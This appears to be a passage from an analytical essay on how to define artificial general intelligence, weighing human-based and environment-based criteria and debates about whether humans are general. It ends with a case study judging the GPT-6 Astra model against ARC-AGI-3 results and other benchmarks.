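Morris and colleagues classify AI systems as narrow or general and rate their performance. A general system earns a performance level by reaching it on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. They class Deep Blue as an "Exceptional Narrow AI" and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a "Superhuman Narrow AI". In September 2023, they rated the leading language models as "Emerging AGI" because the models were competent at short essays and simple programming but not at most other tasks. They thought that "Competent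 AGI", which no public system had yet reached, came closest to what many people had meant by AGI.

The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill, so the standard is higher than it looks. If one adult in a hundred plays the violin, the median violinist plays better than 99.5% of adults. No person matches the median skilled practitioner in all of law, medicine, accounting, programming and dozens of languages. A Competent AGI might, and it could then beat any individual human at most of the tasks on a long list of skilled work. This level therefore comes close to meeting the criterion of outcompeting humans across many environments, although the word "competent" suggests the ability of an ordinary person.

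Morris and colleagues say that definitions should focus on "capabilities, not processes", so an AGI does not have to think, understand or feel as humans do. They criticise Gubrud's original definition for comparing machines with the human brain in complexity and speed, arguing that language models succeed without learning as people do. But a machine could exceed the brain in both respects without copying it, so Gubrud's definition uses the brain more as a standard of comparison than as a design to copy.

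The Levels framework uses humans mainly as a yardstick, though its choice of tasks also makes them a template to a lesser extent. Morris and colleagues want the tasks to be ones that people value, and say that testers can show that a system is not an AGI at a given level by finding things that people can typically do and it cannot. A machine could fail such a test by lacking a peculiarly human skill. However, it only has to pass a large majority of the tasks, so it could lack some human skills altogether. The top level also includes skills that no human has, such as communicating with animals, so the scale extends beyond what can be measured against human performance.

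Goldfeder and colleagues object that the definition stresses doing tasks over learning them, and so demands a breadth and level of performance that is impossible with finite resources. The objection is reasonable against a definition that covers every computable task, but less convincing here, because people with finite brains already do these tasks collectively, and Morris and colleagues require the ability to learn new skills.

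Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, consider the Levels framework a valuable starting point but argue that generality "manifests in degrees rather than as a binary property". Suppose two systems do almost everything as well as an unskilled person, but one matches the median skilled adult on 45% of tasks and the other on 2%. Both are Emerging AGI, though the first is much closer to the next level. Morris and colleagues could reply that their definition of generality, the range of tasks on which a system reaches a threshold, already allows for degrees. They also want developers to publish the mixture of levels a system reaches, which would show the difference between these two systems that the labels "narrow" and "general" leave out.

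Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose six grades of generality instead:

| Grade | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| G.0 | Nothing in any domain |
| G.1 | One specific task |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that need different mental abilities |
| G.4 | Tasks in most domains of human cognition |
| G.5 | Every human cognitive task |

The Go-playing program AlphaGo is graded G.1, a Waymo self-driving car G.2, and the language models ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet G.3. The Levels framework has no separate categories for AlphaGo and the car, since both are narrow. But only the two highest G grades require a machine to match a human template. A machine that had mastered a thousand domains unknown to humans, but only a few of ours, would therefore stay at G.3 with ChatGPT-3.5.

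## Whether the human standard is anthropocentric

A definition is anthropocentric if it treats features specific to humans as features of intelligence itself. A scale that gives a master of a thousand nonhuman domains the same grade as ChatGPT-3.5 can be criticized as anthropocentric, and the human-form criterion even more so. One argument for this criticism is that a mind could learn very widely without human instincts, senses or overall ability, so resembling a human is not necessary for general intelligence. Another is that humans are themselves specialists, so resembling one is not sufficient.

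The two arguments are hard to accept together. People who make the first usually assume that humans are general and ask which human features make them so. Under the second argument, humans are not general, which leaves no agreed example of general intelligence.

### A general mind weaker than ours

Yudkowsky bases the first argument on the evolution of the human brain, which built on the brains of earlier primates. People therefore inherited what those primates could do, along with talents that suited early humans in particular, such as running, throwing stones and outwitting each other. People can also learn shipbuilding and algebra, but nobody knows how much this wider ability depends on the older ones. A mind might have the wider ability without most of the others. It might be weaker than a human mind and still learn far more kinds of things than a chimpanzee can.

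Yudkowsky adds that such a mind would not be like a disabled human. Someone who can't recognise faces still has nearly all of the human inheritance, including a sense of balance and a feel for other people's moods. The weaker general mind might have neither. It could be a program that can learn almost any subject, such as accountancy or tide prediction, but needs ten years for each and never gets better than a mediocre trainee. No person has that combination of broad learning, low ability and few instincts.

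This program fails the human-form criterion because it doesn't resemble an ordinary human, let alone an enhanced one. It also fails the environment criterion because a trained person would beat it at every subject. One could easily adjust the environment criterion by requiring a lower level of performance across the same wide range. Lowering the level would not help with the human-form criterion, since the program is also unlike a human of low ability.

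One could object that such a mind is impossible because general learning depends on the instincts the argument leaves out. Programmers, for example, think about code with brain areas that evolved for seeing and hearing, and apprentices learn by copying. A mind without such instincts might be unable to learn.

Some human cases count against this objection. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing before she was two and later earned a university degree, and many people who have never walked have learned demanding professions. These cases suggest that a general mind can do without any one of several human abilities, and sometimes two, but they do not show that it could do without all of them at once. Keller still had her sense of touch, a strong wish to communicate and an exceptional teacher.

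The first argument therefore rests on a possibility that seems likely but that nobody has demonstrated. Even if a general mind needs something that serves the same purpose as imitation or eyesight, it need not have the human version. For example, a program could learn law from statute books and court records without watching a lawyer. So the objection supports, at most, requiring some of the same mental functions as a human, which is a much looser likeness than the criterion suggests.

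### The case that humans are specialists

The second argument became a public quarrel in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence was "complete BS". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he objected because the term really means human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is highly specialised. He said that people think of themselves as general, "but it's simply an illusion."

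LeCun had made the same complaint in a talk described in Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*, where he pointed out that people can imagine only the problems they can imagine. This is trivially true, but it is a reminder that humans might be missing whole subjects without noticing, just as a chimpanzee presumably doesn't notice that it is missing algebra.

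The writer Kevin Kelly, on his blog The Technium, lists five "heresies", one of which is that humans do not have general-purpose minds and AIs won't either. Yampolskiy, in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, objects to treating AGI and human-level AI as synonyms, because "humans are not general intelligences." He describes the goal of AGI research as a machine that can achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Humans can do that too, so this description excludes them only if "wide" means something close to "complete".

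LeCun set out the argument at length in a February 2026 paper with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv. They distinguish two reasons people give for calling humans general. The first is that an average educated adult can do many kinds of thing, such as plan, move about, handle small objects and think abstractly. The second is that humans can specialise in any task, whether medicine, plumbing or chess.

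Against the first reason, Goldfeder and colleagues suggest asking an average adult to play chess like a grandmaster or compose a symphony like Beethoven. Against the second, they discuss Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the best chess player ever. No human has adapted to chess further than Carlsen, yet ordinary chess programs, which aren't particularly hard to write, beat him easily. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. They add that many animals can do things that people cannot do well, such as navigating by echolocation.

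One explanation for which tasks humans find easy is evolutionary. Humans find walking easy and chess hard because their ancestors needed to walk but did not need to play chess. For computers, chess is easy and walking is hard, a contrast known as Moravec's paradox. On this view, people adapt very well within the range of tasks they evolved to address and poorly outside it.

### Whether the human standard is circular

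Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that both reasons are circular, because people define generality in human terms and then present humanity as the perfect example of it.

A standard defined by a single example can still be useful. For decades, a metal bar kept near Paris defined the metre. Saying that this bar was one metre long was uninformative, but people could still use it to measure other things. Likewise, if generality is defined by reference to humans, it can still be informative to call a machine general, even though calling humans general is not. The circularity is a problem only when someone presents human generality as a discovery, for example as evidence that general minds are easy to build.

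We can also learn something about humans by comparing them with other animals. The choice of tasks might bias this comparison, since a list written by humans would favour algebra, and one written by chimpanzees might favour climbing and cracking nuts. But humans can learn to do much of what is on the chimpanzees' list, though often clumsily or with tools, while chimpanzees can learn to do very little of what is on the humans' list. This difference doesn't depend on treating humans as the standard.

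Echolocation is a similar case. Some blind people learn to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes. They are much worse at it than bats, but no bat has learned a human skill for which it had no instinct. Engineers have also built sonar, which gives people some of the benefits of echolocation without changing their ears.

Goldfeder and colleagues see a contradiction in Chollet's statement that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense". The statement is contradictory only if "general" means "able to do everything", and people rarely use the word that way. A general practitioner, for example, doesn't perform heart surgery. If generality comes in degrees, human intelligence can be general and still have limits.

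Like Rao, whose objections appear below, the four researchers give an unflattering explanation of why people overrate themselves. They suspect an "urge for self-flattery" and difficulty noticing one's own limitations. They may be right, but this doesn't settle the question, because people can hold a true belief out of vanity.

### What chess shows

Losing to a computer shows that a person is less capable at that task, without showing that her intelligence is less general. A person who reached a moderate level at every game ever invented would be very general, even if a specialised program could beat her at each one. Carlsen's defeats and most people's failure to write symphonies are therefore not direct evidence of how narrow human intelligence is.

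A better version of the argument starts from the claim that playing chess better than Carlsen is objectively easy in computational terms. If so, humans fail at some objectively easy tasks but succeed at some objectively hard ones, such as walking over rough ground. Their abilities would then look patchy, which does count against generality. But it is not clear that chess is objectively easy, because good programs examine a huge number of positions, and the task is easy only for a machine that can do this quickly.

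LeCun likewise says that people "suck" at chess because they lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of possible moves. This makes chess a poor example against the human-form criterion, which concerns humans with *enhanced* abilities. Speed and memory are the most obvious abilities to enhance, and someone with enough of both could search the tree as a computer does. To show that an enhanced human would still be a specialist, a critic needs a task at which humans fail for some other reason, such as being unable to form the right concepts. Humans would find it hard to name such a task, which is partly LeCun's point. However, people can sometimes work with things they cannot picture. Mathematics students, for example, routinely calculate distances in ten-dimensional space.

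Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, used the same example to argue the opposite. According to The Decoder, he replied that Carlsen has finite memory and limited time, but that it is amazing that humans could have invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. The ease of writing strong chess programs also supports his side, because people who wanted to see better chess than they could play learned to build something that played it. Humans have adapted to chess very well if making tools counts as adapting, but not if only the unaided brain counts. By that second standard, an aeroplane designer who needs a pencil would also be bad at designing aeroplanes.

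### General and universal intelligence

Hassabis's main reply was that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it is learning. But he argued that the architecture of a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that the human brain is approximately such a system.

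Hassabis put this in terms of Turing machines, which are idealised computers that follow a short list of rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. Some can carry out any computation that any computer can, given the right program on the tape. A patient person with a pencil and unlimited paper could follow the same rules, so in this sense a human can compute anything computable.

A person could carry out a chess program's steps on paper, but this doesn't show that the person could match the program in a practical amount of time. If the program takes ten billion elementary steps to choose a move and the person completes one per second, each move would take about 317 years. An emulation of that person's brain running 10,000 times faster would still need about 12 days.

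The ability to compute anything computable is also too broad a standard for general intelligence. A home computer from the 1980s could run any program if it had enough time and memory, but nobody would call it generally intelligent. The writer Venkatesh Rao argued in *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism* (2021), four years before the quarrel, that this ability is not general intelligence, and added, "I don't believe humans are AGIs either." He had already written in a thread that February that "there are no general intelligences". Rao later suggested that even a salamander's brain might count as a Turing machine with a finite memory, though salamanders are not general in any practical way.

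Hassabis could answer that he was talking about learning anything computable, whereas the home computer only runs what someone else has written. Learning means finding the right program, which is much harder than running it. With unlimited time, though, even a very simple procedure could find it by trying every possible program in turn until one fitted the data. If the right program were 100 bits long, a computer testing a billion candidates a second might need up to 40 trillion years. Unlike this procedure, people find useful answers within a lifetime, so a definition of general intelligence cannot leave out time.

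Goldfeder and colleagues deny that humans are universal or general in Hassabis's sense. They argue that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, which they don't think is obvious, finite memory, time and attention limit people to "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

A simple count suggests that a human brain can represent only a tiny fraction of possible rules. Consider rules that take the answers to 50 yes-or-no questions and give a single yes or no. There are 2^50 possible sets of answers, or about 1.1 quadrillion, and a rule can give yes or no for each set, so there are 2^(2^50) possible rules. A brain that stored a quadrillion bits could be in at most 2^(10^15) different states. The fraction of the rules it could represent is therefore at most 1 divided by a number written as a one followed by about 38 trillion zeros.

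But a computer with 125 terabytes of storage, which is also a quadrillion bits, would have the same limit. More storage wouldn't help much, because each further question doubles the number of bits that a typical rule needs. The argument therefore shows that every physical system can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, not that humans are specialists compared with machines. If that limit makes a system a specialist, then a thermostat, a chimpanzee, a human and any future machine are all specialists, and we need another word for the difference between the thermostat and the human.

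As with the no-free-lunch theorems, almost all the tasks being counted are patternless problems that nobody will ever need to solve. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that an agent that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks will have almost none for each. This is convincing if every task needs separate effort, but someone who has learned arithmetic doesn't have to learn it again for carpentry, cooking and tax returns. They acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have something in common, and warn that it can hurt when the tasks compete for the same resources. How many tasks a finite mind can learn therefore depends on how much they overlap, and counting possible tasks doesn't measure that.

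### Whether the dispute is about a word

LeCun accepts that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent." *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a post on LessWrong, points out that this would meet most people's definition of AGI. It suggests that the sensible position closest to his is that "AGI" is a poor name and "human-level AI" a better one.

Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that words matter when they name a field's goal. If researchers believe that humans are general, they may try to copy humans and neglect valuable tasks that humans cannot do. This is a good reason not to use the human-form criterion as a research goal. It is less clearly a reason to deny that humans are general, since a researcher could believe they are and still want machines that do other things.

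They propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" as the goal instead. A system would have it if it could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure progress by how quickly the system learns new tasks. They reject human performance as the standard for benchmarks, but their definition still compares the system with humans, because it has to exceed them. The system doesn't have to resemble a human, since the definition leaves open how it works and includes nonhuman tasks.

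A system that met this definition would satisfy the environment criterion after enough practice. It would also have what many people mean by general intelligence, even though Goldfeder and colleagues present the definition as an alternative to generality. They write that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the one that folds our laundry. That may be good engineering advice, but a system that could learn to do either better than any human would be more general than anything in nature.

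Some of the disagreement is empirical. Hassabis expects one architecture to be able to learn almost anything, while Goldfeder and colleagues expect no single system to adapt as humans do and recommend combining many specialised ones. Evidence about which approach works better could settle that question even if people still disagree about what to call the resulting system.

### Human scores on nonhuman measures

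Armstrong made a different argument for human narrowness in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*. He pointed out that people solve problems well when they come in familiar forms that suit human learning, but would probably be hopeless at predicting what a complicated, randomly chosen Turing machine would do. He therefore expected humans to score very low on the scale behind AIXI. In the later discussion, he said that as far as he could tell, every measure that did not favour humans ranked them as nothing special.

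Wei Dai replied that nothing with limited computing power can predict random Turing machines. This greatly weakens the example, because a test that every physical system fails can't show a limitation specific to humans. Humans might still do worse on such a test than other physical systems, but there is very little evidence about this. On most of the tests that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analysed, humans were more general than the animals and programs.

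If a measure reliably ranked a few hundred lines of code above every human, one could conclude either that humans are not very intelligent or that the measure is a poor guide to intelligence. The second conclusion seems safer, since nearly everyone counts humans as a clear example of general intelligence and nobody counts the code as one, unless the measure had already been useful in other ways, such as predicting which systems would learn new trades.

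Wei Dai thought that evolution had produced as good a general intelligence as one could reasonably expect, and pointed out that people can specialise in hundreds or thousands of domains that evolution never prepared them for. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that humans adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved for. A defender of the claim could reply that modern professions draw on evolved abilities, such as planning and spatial reasoning. But if those abilities are enough to learn chemical engineering, programming and law, they are what most people mean by general intelligence.

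Counting trades favors humans, however, because a trade exists only if people can do it. Useful activities that no human could learn wouldn't appear on any list of occupations, even if they outnumbered trades ten to one.

Natural problems are less biased, because nobody designed them to suit human minds. Humans have learned to predict eclipses, eradicated smallpox and travelled to the Moon. They have also failed to forecast the weather in detail more than a few weeks ahead, and they spent decades unable to predict the shapes of most proteins before they built AlphaFold. This list is still selective, since people notice the problems they can describe, but it includes varied successes that human instincts cannot explain.

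Armstrong agreed that humans are extremely successful, but thought this might only mean that "a minimum of understanding and planning go a long way". He added that societies took a very long time to accumulate their present power. He considered people in organisations, or people with computers, closer to general intelligence than individuals alone. If he is right, someone who copied a human mind would also have to copy its ability to learn from others, or give the copy another way to acquire their knowledge.

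A later comment in the thread argued that humans could be this successful and still rank low on an absolute scale. Evolution increases intelligence slowly, and a technological explosion begins as soon as some species crosses the necessary threshold. That species will probably be only just above the threshold, because the explosion is much faster than any further evolution. On this account, humans could be general enough to reach the Moon and still be among the least general minds capable of doing so, which would make the human standard low but not false.

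### Enhanced traits and the bus timetable

The human-form criterion also depends on the idea of enhancing human abilities, which Rao objects to in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*. He argues that people imagine "super" versions of traits they see in themselves, such as intelligence, intention or sentience, without a clear account of the ordinary versions. He includes "general intelligence" among these ill-defined traits.

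Rao thinks the mistake often begins with something measurable. A person can think two moves ahead and a program 30, so it seems there must be a superintelligence further along the same line. He replies that a printed bus timetable arguably thinks 1,000 moves ahead before it repeats, so by this measure it is smarter than anyone who can't memorise it.

The timetable is a good counterexample to any definition of intelligence as the number of moves one can look ahead. Like Block's table of conversations, it contains the results of someone else's thinking. It lists a single sequence of events, whereas a chess player looking ahead must compare many sequences and allow for an opponent trying to disrupt them. If a road closes, the timetable is wrong. Therefore, no single number, whether of moves, facts or operations per second, can define what it means to enhance a human.

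But a brain emulation would start with a whole person and change only the speed. In a comment on Rao's essay, a reader described machines that ran essentially the same algorithms as the brain of the mathematician John von Neumann, but 100 times faster, and that could copy themselves instantly. We don't need a theory of intelligence to see that such a machine could do what von Neumann could do in a hundredth of the time. Rao's objection is much weaker against this kind of enhancement than against projecting a whole mind from one component, such as skill at Go, or imagining new mental qualities that no human has.

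Rao's second objection concerns experience. He borrows the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase that there is "something it is like" to be a bat, and argues that talk of an enhanced mind makes sense only if there is something it is like to be that mind, which he thinks requires experience of a coherent world. A child gets such experience by having a body in a particular place, surrounded by things that are near or far, but a language model gets only text and images collected from the internet, which Rao calls a "junk-heap" of recorded sensations. He considers robots better candidates, and allows that there may even be something it is like to be AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing itself.

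Critics replied that one can discuss what a machine will do without settling whether it has experiences. Training that rewards a model for succeeding at long and varied tasks, such as writing software and making forecasts, encourages it to develop plans and an accurate picture of its surroundings. The critics based their predictions on what the training rewards and on behaviour researchers had already observed in smaller models, neither of which depends on sentience. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave experience out of their survey of definitions, because the view that experience is essential offers no test that a machine could fail.

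This reply is enough for the environment criterion, which depends only on success. The human-form criterion is harder to defend, because experience is a very important part of being human. A machine that did everything a person does but felt nothing would resemble an enhanced human in ability but lack experience, which many people care about more. Defenders of the criterion could say that only similarities relevant to solving problems count. They would then need to know which human features are relevant, and if they knew that, they could define general intelligence by those features without mentioning humans.

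### What likeness is still good for

The best-known defence of the human standard is that humans are the only available example of general intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* calls humans "the textbook example" of general intelligence before criticising the framework that treats them as a benchmark. Goldfeder and colleagues attribute the same defence to the papers by Hendrycks and colleagues and by Morris and colleagues.

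Humans are the only clear example of general intelligence, so staying close to that example is a sensible precaution when trying to build another. Someone who had seen only rowing boats and wanted to cross a lake would be wise to build a boat with oars, even without knowing whether oars were necessary. But defining a boat as something with oars would be a mistake, because the definition would exclude ferries. Similarly, a close copy of a human brain would very probably be general, because it would include whatever matters. A machine unlike a human might or might not be general, and we would have to test it to find out.

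The precaution also works only if the copy resembles humans in the right respects. A program that reproduces human conversation might lack whatever lets people learn a trade. Studying other animals might help to identify what that is. Some people argue that a mouse is already quite general, because it learns to predict and act in the physical world in real time, and that its brain differs from ours mainly in size. If they are right, features that mice and humans share are better candidates for the basis of generality than features that only humans have, and much of the human template is unnecessary.

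A second defence is that a system is easier to predict if it resembles a human. A driving test lasts less than an hour, yet people who pass may drive for decades. The test works because examiners can assume that a new driver recognises a child in fancy dress, is afraid of crashing and will remember tomorrow what a red light means. A machine might complete the same test perfectly and lack any of these traits. Professional examinations are limited in the same way, because they also rely on the fact that a person who passes can usually do many things the exam didn't test.

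Forecasts about AI can also depend on how closely machines resemble humans. A person who can work independently for a month can usually do so for a year, because the extra months require much the same skills. Someone who thinks machines are acquiring those skills might expect the length of the jobs they can handle to grow suddenly once they pass some point. But if machines succeed in a different way, each longer job might be a separate achievement, and the human pattern would be a poor guide.

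This is a good reason to care how closely a machine resembles a person, but only some kinds of likeness support the prediction. A language model can sound like a thoughtful colleague and be unable to remember yesterday's conversation. Human cases are a reliable guide only to the extent that the machine shares whatever makes humans behave as they do, which is much harder to check than how it sounds. They are even less reliable for an enhanced human, since nobody has seen how a person would behave after a thousand years of subjective experience.

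Predictability is also different from generality. A chess program can be narrow and easy to predict, while an alien that could learn anything might be very hard for us to predict. Observers could eventually learn to predict the alien from its past behavior, much as engineers now predict how an aircraft will behave by testing aircraft rather than by studying birds.

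## GPT-6 Astra judged by both criteria

In September 2026, two technology executives said that AGI had arrived, and both had GPT-6 Astra in mind. OpenAI had just released this language model, which can also write programs and operate a computer. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said people might look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." A few days later, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the same claim (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*).

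Huang's company sold OpenAI the chips used to train Astra. He was replying to the head of the firm that built OpenAI's data centre in Texas (TNW, 2026). He had made a similar claim in March (Fortune, 2026), so Astra cannot be what first convinced him. A commercial interest does not make a claim false, but AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

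### Games without instructions

Much of the argument about Astra concerns ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games on a grid from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. Players aren't told the rules or the goal, so they have to try actions, watch what changes and work out what counts as winning. Later levels of a game build on earlier ones. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so a player who tries everything on every square might eventually finish a game but would score badly.

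ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. Because the median excludes people who gave up, matching the baseline is harder than matching a typical tester. People can solve all the games, but not everyone solves each one efficiently. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average tester scored 48%.

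ARC Prize ran Astra with two different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model, which controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and what it remembers between moves. These are the scores on games that ARC Prize does not publish:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
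| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness is the same for every company's model. Under it, Astra could keep any notes it wrote but lost the private reasoning behind each move. OpenAI had complained in July that this forced an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to work out the game again every turn, and that the harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. The Provider Adapter keeps the reasoning and summarises the record when it gets too long.

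Memory made much more difference than extra reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra using the adapter with no reasoning effort beat Astra using the standard harness with maximum effort by 34 points. It also corrects the comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which many outlets, including TNW, had printed. Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, so the like-for-like improvement was still large.

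The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, but the adapter is closer to the conditions of the human testers, who did not forget their reasoning after each move. ARC Prize nevertheless thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. Astra's 62.7% is not directly comparable to the average tester's 48%, because OpenAI gave the human estimate alongside scores on the public games. The more useful comparison comes from the maximum-effort run with the adapter, in which Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

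ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing humans from machines. It calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, whereas the games have fixed rules, definite goals and no randomness. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told ACS, the Australian Computer Society, that the test measures only "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency" and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI.

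Other systems have done well on the games with purpose-built software. According to TNW, Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level when run with a harness from Nvidia. ARC Prize reports that the team that won its first interim award used a small open-source model that treats each game as a programming problem. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the same team later won the full ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. A high score can therefore come from a system designed for these games and little else. This objection is weaker against Astra, which has many other uses and runs with the same memory features in OpenAI's ordinary products.

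OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. It scored 100% with a provider adapter, according to Faisal. Since GPT-6 Astra had already reached 99.9%, the new score adds almost nothing to the evidence about generality.

### Whether Astra outcompetes humans

Whether Astra meets the environment criterion depends first on what it means to outcompete people. If it means having a higher weighted total over all computable environments, nobody can say whether Astra qualifies. That total, Υ, is incomputable, and Legg and Veness's approximation has no human score to compare with a machine's, so better evidence about Astra alone would not help.

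If general intelligence means doing better than people in most environments, Astra qualifies when the environments are ARC-AGI-3 games, at least when it can keep its reasoning. If the environments are jobs, the physical ones count against it, because Astra can't lay bricks or bathe a patient unless someone connects it to a robot. If it beat people at 80% of desk jobs and at no physical jobs, it would win in most environments only if desk jobs made up more than 62.5% of the list. Two people could therefore accept every test result and still disagree about whether Astra qualifies, if only one of them counts jobs like bricklaying.

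Even when the list is restricted to desk work, Astra doesn't clearly outcompete humans yet. OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes per task. The AGI Society also lists 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments. These success rates alone don't show whether people would do better. OpenAI has a test of professional work called GDPval, but EconoTimes (2026) notes that the company published no GDPval result for Astra at launch, so it didn't establish whether Astra met its own definition of AGI, which is based on economically valuable work. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on a new version of GDPval, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. That result compares two AI models, so it doesn't show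 whether either outperforms humans.

On the third reading, a machine outcompetes people when it beats them in direct competition. The ARC-AGI-3 games have only one player, so finishing them in fewer moves shows little about how Astra would do in a negotiation or a market, where opponents react to what it does and may try to mislead it.

Astra's case is stronger if the criterion also requires learning. The number of actions a player needs in an unfamiliar game is a reasonable measure of experience in Chollet's sense, and Astra usually needed fewer than people did. Unless they were as exhaustive as Block's table, stored answers would be of little use in games that Astra had not seen. ARC Prize also examined Astra's notes, which recorded the state of each game in a shorthand of Astra's own, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of moves. In another harness, which allowed it to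 run code, Astra wrote small programs for a maze game with guards. It began with one for navigation, added combat rules and a model of the patrols, and used another program to check its predictions against what happened. The human testers had no such tools, so this run can't show that Astra learns better than people. But it does show that Astra can develop new capabilities as it plays, which a fixed bundle of specialists cannot do.

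However, the games are short, and both harnesses carry information forward only within a game, so the results don't show whether Astra could learn a trade over several months, remember it and build on earlier work.

The 99.9% run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, not counting bonuses, so the same money would have bought nearly 1,500 attempts. Yudkowsky once proposed dividing success by the resources used. On that measure, Astra does better than people if the resource is actions, but worse if it is money.

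Astra looks weakest on evenness across tasks. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but failed a large share of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam. TNW reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found Astra had improved at long pieces of knowledge work but become worse at banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. On one of the firm's tests, Astra's rate of invented answers was 51%, down from its predecessor's 92%. If most people find banking support easier than research mathematics, Astra is stronger on tasks that people find hard than on some they find easier. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' metric would give that pattern a low generality score, but using it would require putting these very different tasks on a single scale, and nobody has agreed on one.

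Reliability matters in the same way. IBTimes UK reports that on a test of analysing real spreadsheets and reports, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts and got each of the others wrong at least once. An employer who could not tell which questions those were would have to check every answer.

### Whether Astra resembles an enhanced human

Astra is easier to judge on the human-form criterion when the criterion specifies a concrete likeness. If it requires a human structure, Astra fails regardless of further test results, because it is not a copy of a brain.

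Likeness in behaviour is harder to rule out. In a Turing test at the University of California San Diego in March 2025, judges took an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they chose the actual humans. The AGI Society relies on such evidence from earlier GPT models when it compares Astra with Turing's test. Astra can probably hold a convincing conversation too. But it invents an algebra for every puzzle and never tires, which is less typical of a person, and its behaviour when it works alone may be much less human than its conversation. This counts against Astra only if the criterion covers how it works alone as well as how it talks.

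Many of the tests in the AGI Society's comparison measure how closely a machine's capabilities resemble a human's. They include Wozniak's coffee test, a test in which a robot enrols as a student, and Nils Nilsson's employment test of whether machines can do the jobs people do. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. The AGI Society concludes that no test is generally accepted, and it notes that Astra has not taken several of them directly. Astra has no body, so it could not make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, even if it could give someone else good instructions.

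Another AI system's success does not make Astra general. For example, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. The AGI Society makes the same point about mathematics. Within days of the claims about Astra, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, but a more capable internal model had produced it. Astra only helped to formalise and check it.

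If likeness means having the same mental faculties, the evidence that Astra resembles a human is suggestive but incomplete. ARC-AGI-3 involves exploring, modelling, choosing goals and planning, which overlap with several of the ten faculties that Burnell and colleagues list, but it doesn't cover social cognition or memory over weeks. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 at zero for storing long-term memories, but that score is too old to apply to Astra. Comparing Astra with a representative sample of adults on all ten faculties could decide this version of the criterion, but no one has done so yet, and claims either way are still guesses about the missing faculties.

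Astra does best on the most abstract kind of likeness, a shared principle. If that principle is adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources, Astra follows it in the games, where it begins without knowing the rules and every action counts. A supporter of the principle might object that Astra's training used far more computing power and text than any person gets in a lifetime. Whether Astra qualifies would then depend on whether training counts as part of the system's resources.

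The word "enhanced" also counts against Astra. If an enhanced human must keep every ordinary human ability, Astra fails because it can't walk. Even if the rule covers only thinking, Astra's uneven results make it doubtful that it qualifies, since an enhanced human should not do worse than ordinary people at easy desk work.

### The claim that AI was already general

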